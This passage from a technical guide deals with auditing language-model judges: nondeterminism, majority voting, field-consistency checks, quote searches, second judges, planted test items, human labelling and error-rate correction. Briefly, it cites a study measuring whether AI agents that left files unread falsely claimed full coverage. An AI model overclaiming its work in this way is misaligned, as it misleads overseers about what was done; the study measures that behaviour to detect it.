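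Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* suggests using the thinking level and a response schema to control determinism instead. A schema reduces the number of possible outputs, but a judge that gives both *supported* and *rejected* substantial probability can still output either. Google also recommends a system instruction with explicit rules, which seems more promising for a judge. A clear definition of *unclear* can move the model's probabilities towards one label, so repeated draws agree more often.

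### Temperature 0 and identical outputs

Even when callers could set the temperature to 0, the same request sometimes produced different text. Google Cloud's *content generation parameters* described such responses as "mostly deterministic", and Anthropic notes that a temperature of 0 never guaranteed identical outputs on its earlier models. At that setting the system always picks the most probable token, so the probabilities must have changed between requests.

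The best explanation is in Horace He's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, September 2025). Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,230 gives 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230, and adding another 4 gives 1,230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it then adds 8 to 1,230 and gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

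A model computes its token scores from very long sums. Servers process requests from many users together in batches, and the software may split up those sums differently depending on the batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. A judge can therefore produce slightly different token scores for the same item at different times, and if two tokens are nearly tied, this may change which one scores higher.

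Horace He points out that repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same chip 1,000 times gives exactly the same result each time. Most of the operations a language model uses to generate text are repeatable in this way. This is evidence against the explanation people often give, that outputs vary because a chip's parallel cores finish in a random order.

Horace He sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then diverged, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then replaced the arithmetic routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were the same.

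Both birthplaces are correct, so different text doesn't necessarily mean a different judgement. A short JSON object might also end before any difference appears. The verdict is more likely to vary when a judge reasons first, because it may write thousands of tokens before the object, and one early change can lead the reasoning to another verdict.

Reproducible arithmetic takes longer. On one GPU, a smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 short replies with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two reproducible versions. Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimizing the code, so later versions may be faster. Auditors who run their own models can use reproducible arithmetic, but customers of a commercial API can't choose how the server does its calculations.

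Losing access to temperature 0 has some benefit for an audit. A judge that assigns probability 0.55 to *supported* and 0.45 to *rejected* would answer *supported* almost every time at temperature 0, so its verdict would look certain. At temperature 1, a few repeated calls would show that the item is borderline.

### The arithmetic of repetition

If an auditor can't remove the randomness, the obvious alternative is to ask several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge has two labels and answers *supported* with probability 0.7 on a particular claim. Then:

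```
two calls disagree            = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3                             = 0.42
majority of five "supported"  = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵  ≈ 0.84
```

The three terms in the second line cover three, four and five votes for *supported*. Two calls would disagree 42 per cent of the time, but a majority of five would be *supported* 84 per cent of the time. Whether that helps depends on whether *supported* is correct:

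| Chance that one call is right | Two calls disagree | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.7 | 42% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 48% | 35% | 32% | 25% |

In the bottom row, the judge is wrong more often than right, so adding votes makes the majority verdict more consistent but also more likely to be wrong.

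An auditor can't work out from a judge's average accuracy how much repeating each call will help. Suppose one judge has an 80 per cent chance of being right on every item. Taking the majority verdict of five calls would raise its accuracy to 94 per cent. Now suppose another judge is always right on 80 per cent of items and always wrong on the rest. Its accuracy would stay at 80 per cent however many calls were made per item, because its errors don't come from sampling.

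With more than two labels, five calls can split two, two and one. The auditor needs a rule for such ties before the audit starts. A natural choice is to record the item as *unclear*.

Repeating only some of the calls can distort the results. An auditor might recheck every flagged claim with five new calls and drop the flag if the majority disagrees. Suppose the judge flags each of 100 claims with probability 0.7 and each of another 100 with probability 0.3. One call per claim gives about 70 + 30 = 100 flags. Rechecking keeps 84 per cent of the 70 and 16 per cent of the 30, which leaves about 64. The count falls by more than a third because rechecking removes flags from both groups but cannot add any to the 30 claims in the first group that the judge happened to pass. Rechecking flags makes sense before accusing somebody of a bad citation, but an auditor reporting a rate should treat flagged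 and unflagged claims the same way.

### How steady judges are in practice

Researchers measure repeat agreement in different ways, so their figures aren't interchangeable. To test stability in their comparison of field orders, Zhang and colleagues called the judge five times per item and averaged the agreement over all ten pairs of calls. Other researchers report how often a call matches the item's majority verdict. If five calls split three to two, 60 per cent of the calls match the majority, but only 40 per cent of the pairs agree. Reporting majority matches therefore tends to make a judge look steadier.

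*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) is the most detailed test of older judges. It had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question at the default temperature of 1 and ten times at temperature 0. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) provides a more recent figure. Its judge, Claude Opus 4.8 at high effort, read each of 774 agent runs eight times and classified whether an agent that had left some files unread admitted this, did not mention them or claimed to have covered everything.

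| Judge | Temperature | Calls per item | Calls that match the item's majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1 | 50 | 86.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1 | 50 | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 10 | 97.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 10 | 92.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Default | 8 | 97.7% |

The newer judge was about as steady at its default setting as GPT-4o mini was at temperature 0. This may be partly because it is a better model, but its task was also easier to repeat. It had three defined labels and a factual record to check, and a program had already settled the runs in which the agent opened every file. Yagubyan, by contrast, deliberately chose pairs of good answers that were hard to tell apart. On a scale from 1 to 10, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-4.1 mini.

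Consistency also differed greatly between questions, which the averages do not show. GPT-4o mini gave the same verdict all 50 times on eight of the 29 questions, and GPT-4.1 mini did so on ten. Each judge also had eight questions on which more than 20 per cent of calls went against the majority verdict. Most of the instability was in coding, writing and reasoning, with very little in factual knowledge. An auditor who repeats only easy items could badly underestimate the variation.

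On average, 13.6 per cent of calls went against the majority verdict, which Yagubyan takes to mean that about one verdict in seven would change on a rerun. This somewhat understates how often verdicts would change, because both the original call and the rerun can depart from the majority. If ties are rare, two calls would disagree between 14 and 24 per cent of the time.

Sampling may not be the only cause of this variation. The study randomized which answer came first, so a judge that always picked the first answer would split about evenly between the two, even with no randomness in its output. GPT-4.1 mini split evenly on one question at temperature 0. Yagubyan attributes the variation at that setting to the provider's servers, but a preference for the first answer could also explain the split.

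On average, a majority vote needed 11 calls to match the 50-call majority 95 per cent of the time, and three calls to match it 90 per cent of the time. On the 15 least stable questions, it needed 15 calls to reach 90 per cent. These figures don't measure accuracy, because the reference is the judge's own majority. Yagubyan recommends ten calls at temperature 0 as a minimum standard, but auditors can no longer follow this with current Claude or Gemini models.

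Verdicts also varied with the prompt's wording and the choice of judge. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning reversed the majority verdict in five of 20 cases, and the two judges' majorities differed on seven of 29 questions. Repeating one prompt with one judge would not have revealed either problem.

Similar variation should appear in strict JSON, since a mask barely affects a judge that already keeps to the format.

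### Rates, rankings and pass marks

Variation in single verdicts often has little effect on a total, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the overclaiming study, all eight calls agreed on 705 of the 774 runs, or 91.1 per cent. When the researchers repeatedly drew one of the eight verdicts per run at random and recalculated the results, every headline rate changed by less than one percentage point. In a typical single pass, about 18 of the 774 verdicts would still differ from the majority, which matters to anyone relying on the verdict for a particular agent.

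*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, had GPT-4o mini judge 200 items per task ten times. The 95 per cent confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. They were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between neighbours in the ranking, so *MÖVE* advises treating the ranks as broad tiers.

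Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question comparison with his judges would contain about 14 verdicts against the majority in each run, enough to reverse some close results. He didn't count actual reversals. If ties are rare and the questions are independent, the standard deviation of one model's win count across runs would be at most about 3.4. An expected score of 55 to 45 would then reverse in perhaps one run in twenty, while 65 to 35 would be safe.

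Most reports give individual scores too narrow a margin of error. Yagubyan found that a single score out of 10 had a margin of error of about ±1.2 points, so if one answer gets an 8 and another gets a 9, each from a single call, the difference doesn't show that the second answer was better.

A rule that fails a system after one bad verdict is much more sensitive to sampling variation than an average is. Suppose a report has ten borderline claims and the judge flags each with probability 0.1. The expected number of flags is one, but the chance of at least one is 65 per cent. Two auditors using the same judge, schema and report would reach opposite results 45 per cent of the time. If an audit has a rule like this, repeat runs should test the whole pass-or-fail decision as well as single items.

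High agreement across repeats can also hide a bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a large evaluation of language-model judges, describes judges that had a test-retest reliability above 0.95 but a severe bias toward answers in a particular position. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, so half of the repeats in a comparison should swap the two answers. Repeated calls also wouldn't expose a claim-checking judge that approved everything, because its verdicts would never change.

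### What to record

An audit's log should separate what the script requested from what the provider applied. For one item, it might contain:

```json
{
  "date": "2026-11-12",
  "route": "direct",
  "model_requested": "gemini-3.5-flash",
  "model_answered": "gemini-3.6-flash",
  "reasoning_level": "medium",
  "temperature_sent": 0,
  "temperature_applied": "provider default; setting ignored",
  "verdicts": ["supported", "supported", "unclear", "supported", "supported"],
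  "parse_status": ["valid", "valid", "valid", "valid", "valid"]
}
```

The two model names in this invented log differ because of a real redirect. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. The API applied the temperature setting for 3.5 Flash but ignores it for 3.6 Flash. An auditor who reran an old script in November could therefore get a different judge and lose the temperature setting without changing any code. If the response names the model that answered, the log should keep that name. Otherwise, the date and the provider's change notes are the best evidence of which model it was.

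An audit can mix two judges if requests that one model refuses fall back to another. Anthropic offers this as a beta option, so an item that Claude Opus 5 refuses on cybersecurity grounds can go to Claude Opus 4.8. This fills gaps in the data, but a different judge then assesses the most sensitive items. The log should mark these items so that the auditor can check whether the result depends on them.

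Reasoning effort has taken over from temperature as the main setting that callers control, and its default varies between models:

| Model | Default if the caller sets nothing |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | No reasoning phase |
| Claude Opus 5 | Reasoning on, high effort |
| GPT-5 | Medium |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Minimal |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Medium |
| Gemini 4 Neon and Hydrogen | High |

The Claude defaults come from Anthropic, the GPT-5 default from OpenAI, and the Gemini defaults from Google and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. A label such as "high" doesn't fix the amount of reasoning. Anthropic changed the number of tokens behind each effort level between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 and advises users to retest the levels. Reasoning also counts towards the token limit, so a script that moves from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 with its old limit may start producing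 truncated JSON objects.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) includes parse status, fallback behaviour and intermediate verdicts in its definition of a reliable judge. It also tests four successive releases of MiniMax-M2 as separate judges, which is sensible because agreement measured on one version may not hold for the next.

Auditors who report only a rate can usually make one call per item and repeat the calls for a random sample to measure the variation. If they call the judge twice on each of 200 items and the verdicts agree on 95 per cent of them, the margin of error on that agreement rate is about 3 percentage points. Auditors who act on individual verdicts need to repeat the call for every item that could lead to action. They should store every verdict as well as the majority, because a five-to-nothing vote and a three-to-two vote give the same label, and reviewers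 need the individual verdicts to see which items were close.

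## How can an audit find wrong judgements that fit the schema?

Repeated calls on the same item reveal inconsistent verdicts, but not a misreading that the judge makes every time. To catch that, the auditor has to compare the judge's output with something else, such as the source text, a second judge's verdict or a person's reading. Some of these comparisons take only a few lines of code and can cover every item. Human review takes longer, so most audits can use it only for a sample.

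### Rules that link the fields

Under the original claim-checking schema, a judge could answer *unsupported* with a confidence of 0. The schema allows each value, but the combination makes no sense. A program can easily catch contradictions like this. For the revised schema, it could require a quote when the verdict is *supported* and forbid one when the verdict is *missing_passage*. Rules about single values also help. In the invoice example from Goh and Mueller, one of the two wrong fields held the date 31 February 2024, which any calendar function would have rejected.

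Ma, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Metamodel-Guided Model Generation with Layered Constraints*, measured how much such rules can add to a strict schema. In their legal experiment, GPT-5.6 Luna decided questions of jurisdiction in cross-border disputes under EU law and returned a JSON record with a conclusion, the type of jurisdiction, the provisions it relied on and a flag for conditional answers. Two graduate students in the field wrote 60 invented cases and settled the reference answers before any run. Like a language-model judge, the model had to give a decision with evidence in fixed fields, although it wasn't judging another text.

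The experiment had four set-ups, each adding to the one before, with three runs per case. In the fullest set-up, a program checked whether the fields agreed with one another and whether the cited provisions were among those supplied. If a record failed, the model received the error messages and could revise it once. The system withheld any record that failed again.

An output counted as a success if it had a valid structure, obeyed the rules, matched the reference answer and passed the system's release step. It matched the reference answer if it had the right conclusion, main type of jurisdiction and conditional flag, and cited at least one of the required provisions.

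| Set-up (180 outputs each) | Valid structure | Matches the reference | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts and output instructions | 180 | 74 | 73 |
| Legal provisions added | 178 | 102 | 96 |
| Strict schema added | 180 | 105 | 101 |
| Checks and one repair added | 180 | 144 | 143 |

Adding the strict schema raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from −3.3 to 9.4, so it may have had no effect. Adding the checks and the repair raised it by 23.3 points, with an interval from 13.3 to 33.9. The definition of success favours the set-up with checks and repair, because it includes the rules that the program enforced. But matches with the reference also rose, from 105 to 144, so most of the gain is real.

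In one case, two Italian parties had agreed to use Swedish courts, but one sued in Italy. The model concluded that the Italian court should decline in favour of the chosen court, but gave the main type of jurisdiction as *exclusive* instead of *agreement*. The program has a rule that links this conclusion to *agreement*, so it reported the mismatch, and the model corrected it.

The program triggered 62 repairs. Forty made a mismatched record match the reference, and three did the opposite. The repairs and checks raised the average number of tokens per output by 37 per cent.

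Of the 176 records that the system released, 33 passed every check but didn't match the reference. Matching the reference didn't guarantee an acceptable answer either. In one answer from the set-up without a schema, the model reasoned that the courts of Amsterdam in particular had jurisdiction because a Dutch trader was based in the Netherlands. Legal experts judged this answer unacceptable, although it met the definition of success.

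In this area of law, the conclusion, the type of jurisdiction and the provisions depend closely on one another, so a program has a lot to check. A claim-checking schema has fewer such links, so an auditor should expect a smaller gain. The earlier invented output about nurses would pass a consistency check, because its false quote, its explanation and its verdict of *supported* all agree.

### Searching for the quote

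A text search would catch that output, because the sentence "Most nurses had worked a night shift in the past month" doesn't appear in the passage. The search and the field rules fit in one short function:

```python
def find_problems(output, passage):
    problems = []
    quote = tidy(output["evidence_quote"])
    verdict = output["verdict"]
    if verdict == "supported" and not quote:
        problems.append("supported without a quote")
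    if verdict == "missing_passage" and quote:
        problems.append("quote from a missing passage")
    if quote not in tidy(passage):
        problems.append("quote not in the passage")
    return problems
```

The helper function `tidy` should remove differences in capitals, spacing and commas, so that the search doesn't reject genuine quotes. It has to keep decimal points, or "4.6 per cent" would match "46 per cent". The search also shouldn't allow changed words. The last ten of the invented sentence's eleven words appear in the passage in the same order, so a search that allowed one wrong word would accept it.

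The search won't catch the error when the judge misreads a genuine quote or cuts it off just before a qualification. A one-word quote like "nurses" will nearly always pass, so very short quotes are worth checking.

Word matching works only for fields that should contain exact words. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) had a model write fictional social-work notes from lists of facts, then checked whether the facts appeared in the notes. Word matching found 68.7 per cent of the concrete facts and 41.3 per cent of the less concrete ones. A language-model judge that read for meaning labelled 81.3 per cent of the facts it checked as grounded in the notes and only 3.8 per cent as contradicted. An auditor who searched the passage for the words of each `explanation` would probably get mostly false alarms.

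### A second judge

A second judge requires at least one more call per item, but it can catch an error such as treating 46 per cent as "most". It should receive the claim and the passage without the first judge's answer, which it might otherwise copy. People can then read the items on which the two judges disagree.

Berriche and colleagues used a second judge to check the first. Their original judge, GPT-5.4, read answers to cybersecurity questions, extracted each model's final answer and marked it against the correct one. Because GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models they were testing, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 re-mark the other nine models' stored answers on 22 of the 23 tasks. The two judges agreed on 99.6 per cent of 437,508 verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.99. No model's score moved by more than 0.22 percentage points,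 and the ranking hardly changed.

Kappa fell to 0.73 on one task, where GPT-5.4's instructions specified a letter although the answers were true or false. An auditor who looked only at the overall 99.6 per cent could easily miss such a fault. Berriche and colleagues corrected the affected verdicts before they calculated any scores.

When answers are simple, a program can provide the second judgement. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) compares a judge with a program that reads the chosen letter from each stored answer. They disagreed 229 times, all on answers from GPT-5 nano and none on answers from two open models. GPT-5 nano had replied in prose to 10 per cent of the questions, and the program couldn't read those replies. The program was at fault here, so an auditor can use disagreements to choose which judgements to check, but not to decide whether the judge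 or the program is right.

Two judges can also agree on the same wrong judgement, and then nobody reviews the item. This is likely when the instructions are ambiguous or when both models were trained on similar text. A high agreement rate therefore can't replace checking judgements against known answers.

### Trust scores for single fields

A second judge can score every field of an output, so a reviewer knows where to start reading. Goh and Mueller's method, published in March 2026, averages the results of five calls to the judge. In one call, the judge must argue that the output is wrong before scoring it. In another, it rates each field from 0 to 100, and in another it picks one of five levels, from "Certain" to "Likely Incorrect".

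They tested it on data that five models had extracted from financial news, personal records, insurance claims and tables, and measured error detection by AUROC. Their method had the highest AUROC on whole outputs for every model and dataset, and it consistently did best on single fields too.

It also did best on a more practical test of how many wrong outputs a reviewer would find by reading only those with the lowest scores. If a dataset contained 40 wrong outputs, the reviewer would read the 40 lowest-scored ones. Dropping any one of the five calls lowered the AUROC by 3.2 to 5.7 per cent, and adding more calls raised it by less than 1 per cent. Scores based on the model's own token probabilities were erratic, and those probabilities weren't available for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

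Goh and Mueller say that their method lets companies review 1 to 5 per cent of cases by hand and automate the rest. This can work only if errors are rare. On their insurance claims, GPT-5 got 77 per cent of fields right but only 30 per cent of documents completely right. The other 70 per cent of documents each contained at least one error, so no ranking could place them all in the 5 per cent that people review.

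The scores rank outputs and are not probabilities of being correct, so an auditor can't add them up to estimate how many verdicts are wrong. The tests also covered extracted data, not verdicts. An auditor can easily check an extracted total against the invoice, but checking a verdict may require the same reasoning that the first judge got wrong.

### Items with known answers

An auditor can also mix items with known answers into the audit without marking them as tests. For the claim check, they are easy to make:

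| Planted item | Right verdict |
|---|---|
| A claim copied word for word from the passage | *supported* |
| The same claim with a changed number | *rejected* |
| A claim with a passage about another subject | *rejected* |
| A claim with a cookie notice instead of the passage | *missing_passage* |

In June 2026, Usami and colleagues used this idea to validate judges that compare two answers. Their first test gave the judge two identical answers, so the only right verdict was a tie. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the signal a light sensor gives in the dark. A judge that always declared a tie would pass this test, so they added a second, in which one answer was better according to the labels of RewardBench 2, a public benchmark.

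The test used 102 answer pairs, matched for similar length, with 17 from each of the benchmark's six subsets. Each judge compared the better and worse answers under both neutral and stricter instructions, and saw each pair in both orders. Ties and invalid outputs counted as failures.

| Judge | Instructions | Preferred one of two identical answers | Picked the better answer | Declared a tie between better and worse |
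|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% | 1 of 204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% | 67 of 204 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% | 3 of 204 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% | 14 of 204 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% | 12 of 204 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% | 15 of 204 |

A fourth judge, Qwen3.8, never preferred one of two identical answers, and when one answer was better, it picked that answer about 90 per cent of the time. With Qwen2.5-32B, the strict instructions cut wrong choices from 35 to 16 but raised ties from 1 to 67. An auditor who tested only identical answers would have rated Qwen2.5-32B as perfect both with and without the strict instructions.

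To pass, a judge had to show with 95 per cent confidence that it preferred an identical answer less than 5 per cent of the time. With no such errors in 102 items, the upper limit is 2.9 per cent. Two errors push it to 6.0 per cent, so gpt-oss-120b missed the mark under neutral instructions even though its observed rate was only 2 per cent. For a run with no errors, the limit is easy to calculate:

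```
upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

A judge's average accuracy can hide poor performance on one type of item. Usami and colleagues later gave 485 new items to a version of Qwen3.5-35B that had passed both tests under both sets of instructions. It never preferred one of two identical answers, and under the strict instructions it picked the better answer 80 per cent of the time. But it did so in only 58 of 154 comparisons (38 per cent) on items about following instructions precisely, which are the items an audit of compliance with instructions would depend on.

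An audit needs to count errors on broken inputs, such as blank answers, separately from errors on real ones. In an earlier test, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical real answers but named a winner in all 80 pairs of blank ones. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate of 67 per cent, although the rate was zero on the real answers and 100 per cent on the blank ones.

The known answers used to test a judge can be wrong. Goh and Mueller found errors in every public dataset they examined for their benchmark, including an examination date recorded as a date of birth. Berriche and colleagues used disagreement among models to find suspicious questions, and an automated check against web sources found wrong labels on 238 of 998 such questions. When a judge fails a planted item, the auditor should first check whether the item's known answer is correct.

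Planted items are good at exposing a judge that approves everything or can't handle a failed download. They are much less useful for checking how a judge handles borderline claims, because an auditor can be sure of the answer only when the item is fairly clear.

### A sample that people label

For the borderline claims, a person has to read the material itself. Berriche and colleagues first checked a random sample of 80 verdicts, ten from each benchmark, and agreed with the judge on all of them. By the formula above, that result still allows an error rate of up to about 3.7 per cent, or roughly 18,000 mistakes across all 486,620 verdicts, nearly all of which were valid JSON.

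They then sampled 120 cases where mistakes were most likely: 60 in which the judge had found no final answer, and 60 in which its verdict differed from a simple text-matching program's. Two people independently labelled all 120 using a written guideline, then settled their few disagreements. The judge was right on 113 (94.2 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of 88.4 to 97.1). Its errors included crediting answers that the model had never settled on and missing answers buried in messy output.

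An auditor can use a random sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong overall and a sample of hard cases to learn how it goes wrong. Pooling the two samples without weights would overstate the judge's error rate.

The human labels should cover every field that matters, not only the verdict. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Llama 3.3 70B filled in six fields about each of 200 prompts, and six people labelled the same prompts. Among the valid outputs, the model agreed with the people's most common answer on all 191 usable items for whether a prompt was fictional, but on only 139 of 182 for whether a prompt requested step-by-step instructions. In all 43 disagreements, the model answered yes and the people's most common answer was no. Errors in one direction skew totals, so an auditor should count false alarms and misses separately.

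### Correcting the flagged rate

With those two error rates, an auditor can correct the total. In the earlier example, the judge flagged 84 of 1,000 claims, caught 90 per cent of the unsupported ones and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest. The flagged share mixes correct and false flags:

```
flagged share = true share × catch rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate
```

Solving for the true share gives:

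```
true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)
           = (0.084 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05)
           = 0.04
```

This recovers the true 4 per cent, but it doesn't show which of the flags are wrong.

The calculation treats the 90 and 5 per cent as exact, but in practice they come from a labelled sample. Suppose the auditor had labelled 100 unsupported claims, of which the judge caught 90, and 100 supported ones, of which it wrongly flagged 5. The table varies one rate at a time across its 95 per cent interval:

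| Rate that varies | Interval | Corrected share of unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, from 100 unsupported claims | 83% to 94% | 4.4% to 3.8% |
| False-alarm rate, from 100 supported claims | 2.2% to 11.2% | 7.1% to 0% |
| False-alarm rate, from 1,000 supported claims | 3.8% to 6.5% | 5.3% to 2.2% |

The estimated share depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate and very little on the catch rate. If the false-alarm rate is above 8.4 per cent, the formula gives a negative share, which means that false alarms alone could explain all the flags. When violations are rare, an auditor should therefore spend most of the labelling effort on claims that are probably fine, to measure the false-alarm rate. The full uncertainty is somewhat wider than any one row shows, because both rates vary at once.

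The sample also has to resemble the items in the audit. If the auditor measured a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent on easy planted items, the corrected share would be 8.3 per cent, and the correction would have achieved nothing.

An auditor can often get a better estimate by checking flagged and passed claims separately. The auditor could read all 84 flagged claims, find the 36 that really are unsupported, and then read a random 200 of the 916 that the judge passed. If one of those 200 is unsupported, that suggests about five among all 916, so the estimate is roughly 41 unsupported claims, or 4.1 per cent. A reasonable range is from 3.7 per cent, counting only the unsupported claims actually found, to a 95 per cent upper limit of about 5.8 per cent. This takes 284 labels instead of 200, but the range is much narrower than 0 to 7.1 per cent, and the auditor also learns which flags to drop.

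### What to keep and report

All of these checks depend on records saved during the run. The model's name, date and settings belong in the log, but they aren't enough for these checks.

| Record | What it makes possible later |
|---|---|
| The full text of every reply, including rejected and retried ones | Reading a doubtful verdict, or parsing the replies again under another rule |
| Each item exactly as the judge received it | Repeating the quote search and spotting failed downloads |
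| The prompt, schema and parser, each with a version number | Telling whether two runs used the same definitions |
| Counts of refusals, truncations, other invalid outputs and retries | Seeing how much is missing and why |
| Every person's label for the human sample | Recalculating the error rates and the corrected total |

Saved replies let others measure the exact effect of changing a scoring rule, because the replies stay the same. When Berriche and colleagues applied two scoring rules from the same benchmark to the same stored answers, one model scored 0.3 per cent under one rule and 80.0 per cent under the other.

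Saving only the totals rules out item-by-item comparisons. *Opening LLM Judges* (2026) reports a gap of 0.094 between its method and a fine-tuned model but has no item-by-item test of that gap, because the fine-tuned model's individual predictions were not saved.

The October 2026 preference audit, *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, kept only digests of its judge's replies. Its parser took the first quoted value that followed a `verdict` key anywhere in a reply. If the judge wrote one JSON object and then a second with a different verdict, the parser kept the first verdict. Without the full replies, nobody can now find out whether that happened in any of the 9,060 cases. Running the judge again wouldn't settle it, because changing a single character of a reply completely changes its digest, so a mismatch wouldn't show whether the verdict had changed.

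In another part of the same project, the researchers did keep the text of rejected outputs. Llama 3.3 70B returned valid fields for 192 of the 200 human-labelled prompts. The other eight outputs were refusals or messages encouraging the user to seek help, and none had hit the token limit. All eight came from the 22 prompts marked as harmful requests about self-harm, so the rate of valid output was 64 per cent for that group, compared with 96 per cent overall. An audit should therefore report refusals for each type of item as well as in total.
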